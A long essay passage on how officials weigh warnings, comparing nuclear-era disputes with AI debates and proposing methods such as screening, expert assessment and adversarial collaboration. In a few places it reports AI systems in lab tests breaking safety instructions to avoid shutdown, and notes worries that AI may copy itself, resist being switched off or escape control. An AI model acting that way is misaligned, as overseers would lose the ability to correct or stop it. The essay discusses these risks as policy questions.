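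Famous cases are a poor guide to how often officials wrongly dismiss warnings. Suppose 1,000 outsiders bring warnings to a government and 20 of the warnings are sound. If officials dismiss half of the sound warnings and 95 percent of the others, they dismiss 10 sound warnings and 931 unsound ones, so about 99 percent of their dismissals are correct. Historians will write about the 10 mistakes, not the 931 correct dismissals. But those mistakes may still have done more harm than the correct dismissals prevented, so a low error rate among dismissals doesn't prove that officials judge warnings well.

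### Fallout from nuclear tests

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb was more than twice as powerful as its designers had expected, and radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. Scientists warned that tests were also contaminating people thousands of miles away. Strontium-90 behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones. Iodine-131 also reaches children through milk and collects in the thyroid.

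The Atomic Energy Commission ran the American nuclear tests and told the public whether they were safe. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, said after the Bikini explosion that the extra radiation in the United States was far too low to harm people, animals or crops. In 1957 the commission gave people living near its Nevada test site a booklet that said, "Your best action is not to be worried about fall-out." When Adlai Stevenson proposed an end to hydrogen bomb tests during the 1956 presidential campaign, Vice President Richard Nixon called the idea "catastrophic nonsense". After more than 11,000 scientists signed a petition that the chemist Linus Pauling had organised against testing, a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect the signatures.

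Officials already had good evidence against these assurances. In 1956, geneticists advising the National Academy of Sciences concluded that any dose of radiation could cause harmful mutations. In 1957, the biologist Edward Lewis compared four groups of people exposed to radiation and found that leukaemia rose with the dose, with no sign of a safe level. The commission had also known since 1951 that fallout from Nevada crossed the country, because the fallout was fogging Kodak's film in New York State. It agreed to warn film manufacturers about coming tests, but did not warn dairy farmers or parents.

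In December 1958 a group of scientists and other residents of St Louis, including the biologist Barry Commoner, began asking parents to send in their children's baby teeth. A baby tooth retains strontium-90 that the child absorbed around the time of birth. The first results, which the physician Louise Reiss published in *Science* in November 1961, showed that levels had risen steadily in children born during the early 1950s. The survey eventually collected about 320,000 teeth. It showed that children were absorbing fallout, but not that any child had become ill.

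The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Fear of fallout helped bring it about, and President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia when he presented the treaty to the public. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments the year before, and they also wanted to stop other countries from developing bombs. The treaty addressed fallout but did not limit the arms race, and the two superpowers conducted more tests after it than before.

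In 1997 the National Cancer Institute estimated that iodine-131 from the Nevada tests had caused, or would cause, between 10,000 and 75,000 cases of thyroid cancer, most of which doctors can cure. A later government study estimated that fallout from all countries' tests would eventually cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans. Both figures come from models, because nobody can tell which cancers fallout caused.

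Eleven thousand deaths is roughly one for every 15,000 people then living in the country. Willard Libby, a member of the commission, had argued that the risk to any one person was tiny compared with the ordinary risks of life, and he was about right. But a tiny risk imposed on a whole population still causes deaths, and the commission had told the public there was no harm at all.

An official who believed that testing prevented a nuclear war could have accepted those deaths, but that belief did not justify keeping the danger from parents. Half of any amount of iodine-131 decays in eight days, so families could have avoided most of it by using powdered milk for a few weeks after each test. The precaution was so easy that even weak evidence would have justified it. The warnings were wrongly excluded, but only partly, because they reached voters and eventually Kennedy.

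The critics also made mistakes. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass claimed that fallout had killed about 400,000 American infants. Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the Livermore weapons laboratory who soon became a prominent critic of the Atomic Energy Commission, checked the claim and estimated at most about 4,000 deaths. Officials were right to ignore Sternglass's figure, which few people now remember.

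### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within two or three years of fielding its first. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop told his readers to expect a Soviet lead of 500 missiles to 30 by 1960.

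The people who vouched for this "missile gap" were highly respectable. A committee of business leaders and scientists had just warned President Eisenhower of the danger in a secret report, which soon leaked. Senator Stuart Symington, who pressed the issue in Congress, had been the first secretary of the Air Force. General Thomas Power, the head of the bomber force, said in January 1960 that 300 Soviet missiles could destroy nearly all American nuclear forces in half an hour. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year and won the presidency.

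The evidence for the claim was much weaker than its supporters' standing suggested. The 1957 estimate described what Soviet factories could produce if they tried, but many people repeated it as a forecast. Soviet engineers were test-flying fewer missiles than a rapid build-up would need. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and found no deployed missiles. Nikita Khrushchev's boast that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages was a reason for worry, but he had an obvious motive to exaggerate.

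The photographs covered only part of the country, so they did not settle the matter. Suppose they showed a fifth of the places where missiles could be. If there were 50 scattered sites, the planes had about a one in 70,000 chance of missing all of them (0.8⁵⁰). If the missiles were grouped at five bases, the chance was about one in three (0.8⁵). An analyst who feared a large hidden force had to assume it was tightly grouped in places nobody had photographed. That was possible, but each new flight that found nothing made it less likely.

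By August 1960, US agencies openly disagreed about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961. The Air Force predicted about 200, the CIA 150, and the Army and Navy 50. A high forecast helped the Air Force get more missiles, while a low one helped the Army and Navy protect their budgets. The Army and Navy's forecast was the closest, even though it served their interests.

That same month the United States recovered its first film from a Corona spy satellite, which had covered more Soviet territory in one mission than all the U-2 flights together. In September 1961, after several more missions, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. Later evidence suggests there were about four. The gap favoured the United States, which already had dozens of intercontinental missiles, about 80 more on submarines and a far larger bomber force.

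Officials who had seen the U-2 photographs were wrong to treat a large Soviet missile lead as likely in 1960. For the public it was a reasonable mistake, because Eisenhower, who doubted the gap, kept the U-2 flights secret until the Soviet Union shot down a plane that May. The effect on policy is harder to establish. Kennedy sped up missile production early in 1961, but his government still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles after satellites had disproved the gap. Pressure from Congress and the Air Force must therefore explain much of that decision.

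The people who had been wrong suffered very little for it. Paul Nitze, who wrote much of the 1957 committee report, helped produce another alarming assessment of Soviet power in 1976 and became President Reagan's arms negotiator in 1981. Pauling had been right that fallout would harm people, but when he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1963, *Life* magazine called it "A Weird Insult from Norway".

### Whether predictions of AI progress were hype

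Critics have long dismissed predictions about AI's future abilities as "hype", and many of those predictions can now be scored. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results for the 38 of the 172 questions that had known answers.

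On four questions about AI, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened, and the experts 24.6 percent. For example, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 percent likely and experts 8.6 percent. All four questions depended on how fast AI was improving, so this is closer to one mistake than to four. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide, so the superforecasters were evidently not sceptical of every new technology.

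Later forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that AI would solve 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026. Most people expected less, but AI reached 94 percent by September.

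Almost nobody foresaw how well AI would do at original mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, and Todd writes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had predicted something of the kind in July 2025, but Gary Marcus, one of the three witnesses at the Senate's AI hearing in 2023, had called the forecast "pure fantasy".

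Todd attributes some of the errors to misreading test scores. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as going from 10 to 20 percent, because both double the score. If progress is steady on that scale, a forecaster who sees a gain of two points and expects two more will soon predict scores that are too low. Todd also assumed that the faster progress that began in 2024 might not last.

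By Todd's count, company leaders were the only group that was too optimistic, though only slightly, since what they promised in six months usually took six to 18 months. Their most quotable predictions look worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of high-profile public claims, had resolved five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei that it would be writing 90 percent of code by then. Geoffrey Hinton, whose reputation does much to get the extinction argument heard, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021. Five claims chosen for their prominence are not a fair sample, but they explain why a reasonable person might distrust announcements from the industry.

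Good forecasts were available to officials who looked for them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median respondent to one survey had expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7 percent. The same respondents were fairly close on several other tests and about 20 points too low on a hacking test. *AI 2027*, the scenario Vice President Vance had read, predicted faster progress than occurred, but not absurdly so. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario and so were assessing their own predictions, found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

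Whether "hype" was a wrongful label depends on when people used it. In a September 2023 commentary, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) argued that it was far from certain that improving existing methods could reproduce the breadth of human intelligence. That doubt was fair at the time, and officials could have heard it and still prepared for the possibility that those methods would succeed. By the summer of 2025, after several years of rapid gains, dismissing further gains as fantasy went against the evidence. The label was still fair for claims about particular dates and products, and forecasters who expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by 2026 were right.

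Forecasters have begun to adjust, and the Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month, as part of a project introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their estimate of AI's eventual importance about twice as much as experts did, while the public's estimate barely moved. Even the new forecasts dated quickly. The survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time the task takes a human expert. The typical expert said 3.4 hours, but a model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

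People who predicted AI's abilities correctly may still be wrong about its dangers. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no relation to how likely they thought human extinction was. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 percent chance of superhuman AI within ten years, and a 5 percent chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe. The official's estimate of the overall risk is then 1 percent. If recent progress raises the first estimate to 80 percent, the overall estimate rises to 4 percent, and an official who had dismissed the danger only because the technology seemed remote should now take it seriously. But the progress provides very little evidence about whether such a system would cause a catastrophe.

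### The race with China

"There's an open secret in DC," the China specialist Samm Sacks told a reporter for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." If she is right, linking an argument to China helps it reach policymakers, much as calling it "crazy" keeps it from them. The argument this most often helps is that China and the United States are racing to build superintelligence and that the winner will dominate the world.

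Officials have used this claim to justify important choices. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. According to Lawfare, a national security law publication, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into military systems, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Opponents of California's SB 1047 warned that the bill would let China take the lead.

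The best-known critic of the claim is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge. In a 2025 paper he called it a dangerous fiction, "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China that the race was between American companies. They said most of China's influential policy advisers did not expect human-level AI soon, China's top leaders had not made it a national target, and nobody had found a Chinese Manhattan Project.

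Chinese policy documents support much of this. According to Transformer, whose reporter wrote a paper on the subject with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the government's main AI plan is about using AI in industry and does not mention human-level AI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also not gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a national crash programme would probably require.

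Transformer also traces the claim to people who gained from it. Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Transformer reports that institutions funded by Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to the existential-risk camp, also helped to shape the Biden administration's thinking about the race. This finding is more credible because Open Philanthropy, under its new name, is Transformer's main funder.

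There is also good evidence of competition. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quotes Sacks calling the American lead over Chinese models "narrow and fragile". Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) say that China has "by no means de-emphasized" state support for human-level AI and is backing several approaches at once, including robots that learn from the physical world. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) cites an October 2025 NBC News report that the technology company Alibaba had publicly embraced superintelligence as a goal. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between the superpowers.

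Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "race" for several different competitions. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and use in physical machines. An American official who hears "China is racing" may think of a secret superintelligence project, when the evidence is mostly about cheap models and factory robots. Chinese companies can be close behind American ones even if their government has not decided to build superintelligence and does not believe it would bring lasting dominance.

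The claim about ordinary competition was sound. The claim about a state race to superintelligence was wrongly let in during 2023 and 2024, when officials had little evidence that China was trying to win such a race, but it has since become somewhat more plausible. In *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of Chinese statements, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in human-level AI but not yet in superintelligence. The Communist Party's theory journal warned in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Days later, Trump said he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", though China's own account of the meeting gives little detail.

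Rendall and colleagues warn that the claim could become self-fulfilling if China decides it has to race because the Americans are. A participant in a Shanghai meeting in 2025 said that the American action plan, which opens with a declaration of a race for global dominance, made it harder for Chinese advocates of safety rules to be heard. Something similar followed the missile gap claims. The Soviet Union had about four long-range launchers in 1961 and more than 1,000 by the end of the decade, though its humiliation in Cuba probably mattered as much as the American build-up.

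The race claim is harder to check than the missile gap was because it is about intentions, which satellites can't photograph. A guest on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) observed that people in both countries also find the claim useful. The policies it supports may have better justifications. For instance, limiting sales of advanced chips to China could make sense purely because armies use the chips.

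### Whether officials admitted the extinction argument too easily

Critics think the extinction argument itself was wrongly let in. The Carnegie Endowment commentary pointed out that by September 2023, talk of superintelligence had reached Prime Minister Sunak, President Biden, congressional hearings and the UN Security Council. Kayser-Bril, who calls the argument an industry strategy, writes that politicians had until then been discussing documented problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that governments set up task forces on the most advanced systems and drafted rules for hypothetical ones while the laws that protect workers and limit surveillance grew out of date.

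The critics have a point about how the argument reached policymakers. In 2023 it rested on reasoning about systems that did not exist, surveys whose typical answer was about 5 percent, and a list of eminent signatories. No AI model had yet broken out of a test. Any official who was convinced by the names alone accepted the argument for a poor reason.

But an argument is wrongly let in only if it also leads to action that the evidence did not support, and governments did little that was burdensome. They held a summit, founded institutes to test AI models and asked companies for information. Biden's executive order of October 2023 made developers report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that few if any existing models had reached. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Even a small chance of catastrophe would justify reporting rules and research.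 No government imposed a long compulsory pause, which would have needed much stronger evidence.

Nobody has measured whether the attention came at the expense of people whom AI was already harming.

### What false alarms cost

In 2023 some people who feared that AI could cause human extinction worried that their campaign was succeeding too soon. If the public expected a catastrophe and none had happened by 2028, the politicians who had spoken up would look foolish, and they might refuse to listen again just as the danger became real. Others replied that AI would by then be so impressive that nobody would think the warnings silly. They were right that AI would be impressive, but people who use a technology happily for years may conclude that it is safe.

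How much a quiet period should count against a warning depends on what the speaker predicted. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. If the chance is 10 percent, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade. If an official starts out thinking that a 10 percent risk and no risk are equally likely, ten safe years should lower the official's confidence in the 10 percent figure only from 50 percent to about 47 percent (0.9 divided by 1.9).

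A confident prediction with a date, by contrast, should lose credibility if the date passes and the prediction has not come true. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80 percent chance of superintelligence by 2028 and another gives 10 percent. If it does not arrive by then, an official who had trusted them equally should reduce the weight given to the first forecaster's view from 50 percent to 18 percent (0.2 divided by 1.1). Advocates who attach early dates to their warnings therefore risk credibility that they may need later to make the same argument. Listeners may also wrongly treat a missed date for superintelligence as proof that it would be harmless.

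Another flaw in scoring extinction forecasts by their outcomes is that the public record can contain only misses, since nobody would be alive to credit a correct forecast. People can check forecasts about earlier steps, such as models breaking out of test environments or doing AI research unaided, and learn from the results.

### Verdicts on the nuclear and AI cases

The table applies the test to each dispute. "Confidence" refers to the verdict on how people treated the argument, not to whether the argument is true.

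| Case | Label used | Evidence at the time | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallout warnings, 1954–63 | "Catastrophic nonsense" | Genetics, leukaemia studies and fogged film all pointed to harm | Wrongful exclusion, though partial | High |
| Missile gap, 1957–61 | Vouched for by generals and senators | Few test flights and no missiles in photographs | Wrongful admission by officials who saw the evidence | High |
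| Nuclear freeze, 1980–83 | Tool of foreign agents | The FBI found that Moscow did not control the movement | Label wrong; merits of a freeze unresolved | High on the label |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | "Propagandizer"; too uncertain | Plausible mechanism, very uncertain size | Research wrongly neglected; deep cuts in arsenals unresolved | Moderate |
| Plain-English questions about nuclear strategy, 1984–85 | Treated as ignorant | The questioner had the training | Wrongful exclusion | Low: one person's account |
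| Nuclear abolition, before and after 2007 | Naive, then respectable | Much the same proposals throughout; verification unsolved | Earlier hearing wrongly refused; feasibility unresolved | Moderate |
| Ban treaty, 2013–17 | "Ideological"; a diversion | Other disarmament steps had already stalled; no nuclear power would join | Distraction charge wrong; doubts about effectiveness sound | Moderate |
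| Disarmament ideas at think tanks | "Very disloyal" to funders | Most of the analysts interviewed admitted holding back | Some wrongful exclusion likely; extent unknown | Low |
| *Gender Shades* and its follow-up, 2018–19 | Outdated software, wrong task | Large measured errors; federal tests soon found bias in face matching | Wrongly dismissed by Amazon | High |
| Gebru's paper on language models, 2020 | Below the bar for publication | One bad estimate among many arguments; reviewers accepted it | Google's handling unresolved; policymakers heard the argument | Low |
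| Extinction warning at the White House, 2023 | "Crazy"; laughter | Theoretical argument with some expert support | No lasting exclusion | Moderate |
| Extinction argument in policy, 2023 | Endorsed by eminent signatories | The same, with no demonstrated escapes | Hearing and cheap measures justified; size of the danger unresolved | Moderate |
| Extinction talk as a distraction from present harms | "Ghost story"; distraction | Experiments found no loss of public concern; nobody measured officials' time | Charge unproven | Moderate |
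| Extinction talk as a corporate plot | Hype; marketing | The warnings predate the companies | Wrong about the origin; partly right about how companies use it | High on the origin |
| Pausing or slowing AI, 2023–26 | "No realistic way" | No means of checking on rivals | Objection sound in 2023; later proposals unresolved | Moderate |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Not based on "empirical evidence" | Little evidence of catastrophic harm, much of it held by companies | Unresolved | Low |
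| Forecasts of rapid AI progress | Hype; "pure fantasy" | Several years of fast gains by 2025 | Wrongly dismissed by 2025; fair for some dates and products | Moderate |
| Race with China to superintelligence | Being tough on China | Close competition, but little sign of a state race in 2023–24 | Strong claim a wrongful admission; ordinary competition real | Moderate |

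## How policymakers could weigh arguments more fairly

A minister's office cannot study every argument it receives, so it will always need a filter. Doctors face a similar problem and use screening tests, which are quick and cheap but make mistakes at a fairly predictable rate. A doctor who knows that rate can decide which patients need a better test. Similarly, an office could estimate how often its first impressions of arguments are wrong and use that to decide which arguments to study more closely.

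### The filter as a screening test

Suppose an office receives 100 arguments about AI in a year, and 20 are sound. Staff judge them by first impressions, such as the speaker's title and how odd the claim sounds. They let through 70 percent of the sound arguments and 30 percent of the unsound ones.

| | Sound | Unsound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 14 | 24 | 38 |
| Rejected | 6 | 56 | 62 |
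| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

An admitted argument is about 37 percent likely to be sound, and a rejected one about 10 percent. First impressions are therefore better than picking arguments at random, which would give each a 20 percent chance of being sound. But most of the arguments that staff admit are unsound, and staff have rejected six sound ones.

Whether a rejected argument is worth a second look depends on the stakes. Suppose one in ten rejected arguments is sound, a two-hour review costs $200 in staff time, and reviewers recognise half of the sound arguments they see. The office then pays about $4,000 for each sound argument it recovers. That is too much for an argument about the layout of a form, but well worth paying for one about a disaster that would cost billions. Reviewing all 62 rejected arguments would take about three working weeks, while reviewing the dozen with the highest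 stakes would take three days.

The reviewers need a different method from the staff who did the first screening, because if they also judge arguments by title and tone, they will repeat the same mistakes. These error rates are invented, and the real ones could be higher or lower. An office could estimate its own by thoroughly reviewing a random sample of the arguments it rejected last year.

### When agreement adds nothing

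Suppose a second office with the same error rates also rejects one of these arguments. If its staff judged it independently, the chance that the argument is sound falls from about 10 percent to about 4 percent. If they rejected it only because they had heard about the first rejection, the chance stays at about 10 percent.

The general rule comes from Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, a philosophical paper on how laypeople should choose between experts who disagree. Let H be a claim that expert X believes. A listener who learns that Y believes it too should multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

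P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, given that X does and H is false)

If Y is a disciple who repeats whatever X says, the probability that Y agrees is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y repeats X only 40 percent of the time, as long as Y is equally likely to do so when X is right and when X is wrong.

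A second person's agreement with a claim counts only if they would sometimes have noticed the first person's mistake. They can do that even if they learned of the claim from the first person, for instance by thinking of objections the first person missed and testing the claim against them. So an aide who hears an argument called "fringe" should ask whoever called it that whether they have read it and which step is wrong, because the office can then check that step.

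### Five ways to judge an expert

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to judge experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each of them, third parties' assessments of them (including credentials), the experts' interests, and their past success. All five help, but each has problems when applied to AI.

A layperson usually can't check the technical premises of an argument. Goldman suggests watching experts debate, because an expert who answers every objection while the other has no reply probably knows more. He warns against trusting quickness and polish, which a well-coached witness can have without knowing the subject. Debates about AI rarely produce such a clear winner, since both sides have rehearsed their replies for years. A listener may then judge by fluency, as the defence analysts did when they mistook Carol Cohn's plain English for ignorance.

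Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman thinks people in the same field very often share influences, even when they have never met. AI researchers read many of the same books and attend the same few conferences. The count also depends on the question asked, as the surveys by AI Impacts and University College London showed.

Policymakers can't rely on credentials to tell them which arguments are sound. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that their views of the risk differ so much that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. Someone with a credential in machine learning also may not have studied the argument in question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence",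 the idea behind Yoshua Bengio's warning that AI systems may resist being switched off.

Goldman discusses experts' interests, citing a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of research on new cancer drugs. Thirty-eight percent of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those with drug company sponsors. If only one of two experts has such an interest, a layperson should favour the other. But Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what to do when every expert may have one, or when nobody can tell who does. This is usual in AI policy, where companies want customers, academics want grants and campaigners want donations.

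Bias also has sources other than money. Mizrahi argues in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices. That is a good reason not to treat expertise as a cure for bias, though a biased expert may still know far more than an unbiased novice.

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be the best evidence that they can be trusted. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether one happens. Someone whose predictions keep coming true earns trust even from people who can't follow the method. Officials can use existing records of forecasts about AI's abilities, but those records provide little information about its dangers.

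*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls the alternative, in which novices assess the issue themselves, extremely unpromising because experts are better trained. But officials are better placed than Goldman's novice because they can commission new analysis, require experts to disclose their interests, and pay people who disagree to work together.

### Finding the premise in dispute

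An office can start by breaking two opposing arguments into premises and finding the ones that conflict. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) did this on a large scale. They used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast and sort the premises into current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The models then compared optimists with pessimists, including people who had never debated each other.

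On existential risk, 40 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 percent about forecasts, 19 percent about current facts, and 11 percent about values. Current facts made up a larger share of the premises, at 39 percent. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can permanently control superintelligence, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether humanity could recover from a failure.

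Forecasts made up an even larger share of the root disagreements about jobs, at 48 percent. On AI companions, speakers also disagreed about values and about what counts as a real human connection. That part of the study was small, and the greater role of values and definitions was not statistically significant.

Officials need to know what kind of disagreement they face because each kind is resolved differently. Research can narrow a dispute about causes, and a forecast with a date can be checked when that date arrives. Whether a friendship with a chatbot counts as a friendship is a question of values that no experiment will settle, so legislators have to negotiate over it. The results also suggest that "doomer" and "shill" poorly describe what divides the camps, since most of the stated disagreement is about how the technology will behave.

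Koçak and colleagues analysed what guests said on one podcast, which leans towards science and technology, and they make no claim about anyone's private motives. Language models did most of the analysis, though two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments. The study did not test whether officials would make better decisions with this kind of map.

An aide could make a smaller map by hand. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that a person can follow equally well. The aide would list four to eight smaller questions on which the main one depends, decide which of them reasonable forecasters would answer differently, and write each of those as a neutral question with two answers that contradict each other.

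Swoboda and colleagues did something similar with the common reply that people could simply switch a dangerous AI off. Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that humans would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues list the ways people could intervene: declining to build a superintelligence, keeping control of the resources it needs, not automating the whole economy, keeping it away from weapons, or shutting it down.

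Some people who warn about advanced AI think that deciding not to build it is the only safeguard that would come in time, because a system that plans and persuades better than people could get around the others. A sceptic who disagrees has to explain which other safeguard would hold and why. That question is much more useful for a hearing than whether the idea sounds like science fiction.

### Making opponents work together

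In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work out together what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes one they ran in April and May 2023. They recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

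Hardly any participants adopted the other side's view. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 percent to 20 percent. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice after the release of GPT-4.

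Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding can't explain the gap. The participants also found few short-term questions whose answers would narrow it. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, by 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap on average.

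The project was better at identifying what the groups disagreed about. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of very bad outcomes from AI at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. An official who had heard the groups described only as "concerned" and "sceptical" would not have guessed that their long-term estimates were so close.

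Officials also don't need the two groups to agree on a probability if both estimates fall on the same side of the threshold at which a policy becomes worthwhile. A light reporting rule that is worthwhile above 0.1 percent is justified by either group's estimate, though the sceptics' is barely high enough. A costly pause that is worthwhile only above 5 percent is justified only by the worried group's estimate. One sceptic went further and wrote that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policies as a 25 percent chance.

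Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff helped to find the worried participants, so that group does not represent AI experts in general. However, the lack of agreement is typical of adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) heard from 29 scholars from 13 such projects, and only about a third reported changing their beliefs. One said that instead of changing their minds, people "just open them a little wider". Nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied, so the overall results are probably worse.

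Superforecasters and specialists may agree more on narrower questions. In a comment on *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty*, the head of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that the two groups have tended to agree fairly closely on how AI affects biological and cybersecurity risks. An office that can fund only one collaboration might learn more by asking about engineered viruses than about the fate of humanity.

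### Scientific panels

Governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 commissioned the International AI Safety Report to give officials a common account of the evidence. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with Bengio as chair. It made no policy recommendations. It reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. An official who reads this can see that the argument is neither a consensus nor a fringe belief.

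The United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, and the panel's 40 members published a preliminary report in July 2026. They discuss sexual deepfakes, lost jobs and the concentration of power alongside loss of control, so readers can consider these risks together without first choosing a camp. They write that there are no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and that in laboratory tests AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

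The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers need evidence to act but may get it too late to use. Casper and colleagues made a similar argument for adopting reporting rules early. Officials can now cite a United Nations panel for this argument, which is much safer for their careers than citing an advocate. The 2023 extinction statement gave them similar protection, but the panel also provides reasons and references.

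The panel's members broadly agree with the report, but none has to endorse every point. This rule lets 40 people from very different countries publish together, but it also hides which members doubt which claims. If the panel published a vote on each main finding, officials could tell near-unanimous claims from ones that barely passed.

It is too early to say whether the panel has changed any policy. Members presented their findings to governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, their next report will inform a second meeting in New York in May 2027. The United States may pay little attention. It was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members, and *Time* reported that it had declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

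### Disclosure and witness lists

Experiments have produced mixed evidence on disclosure as a remedy for hidden funding. In a study published in 2005 by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guesses were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The people guessing did not discount the advice enough and ended up worse off.

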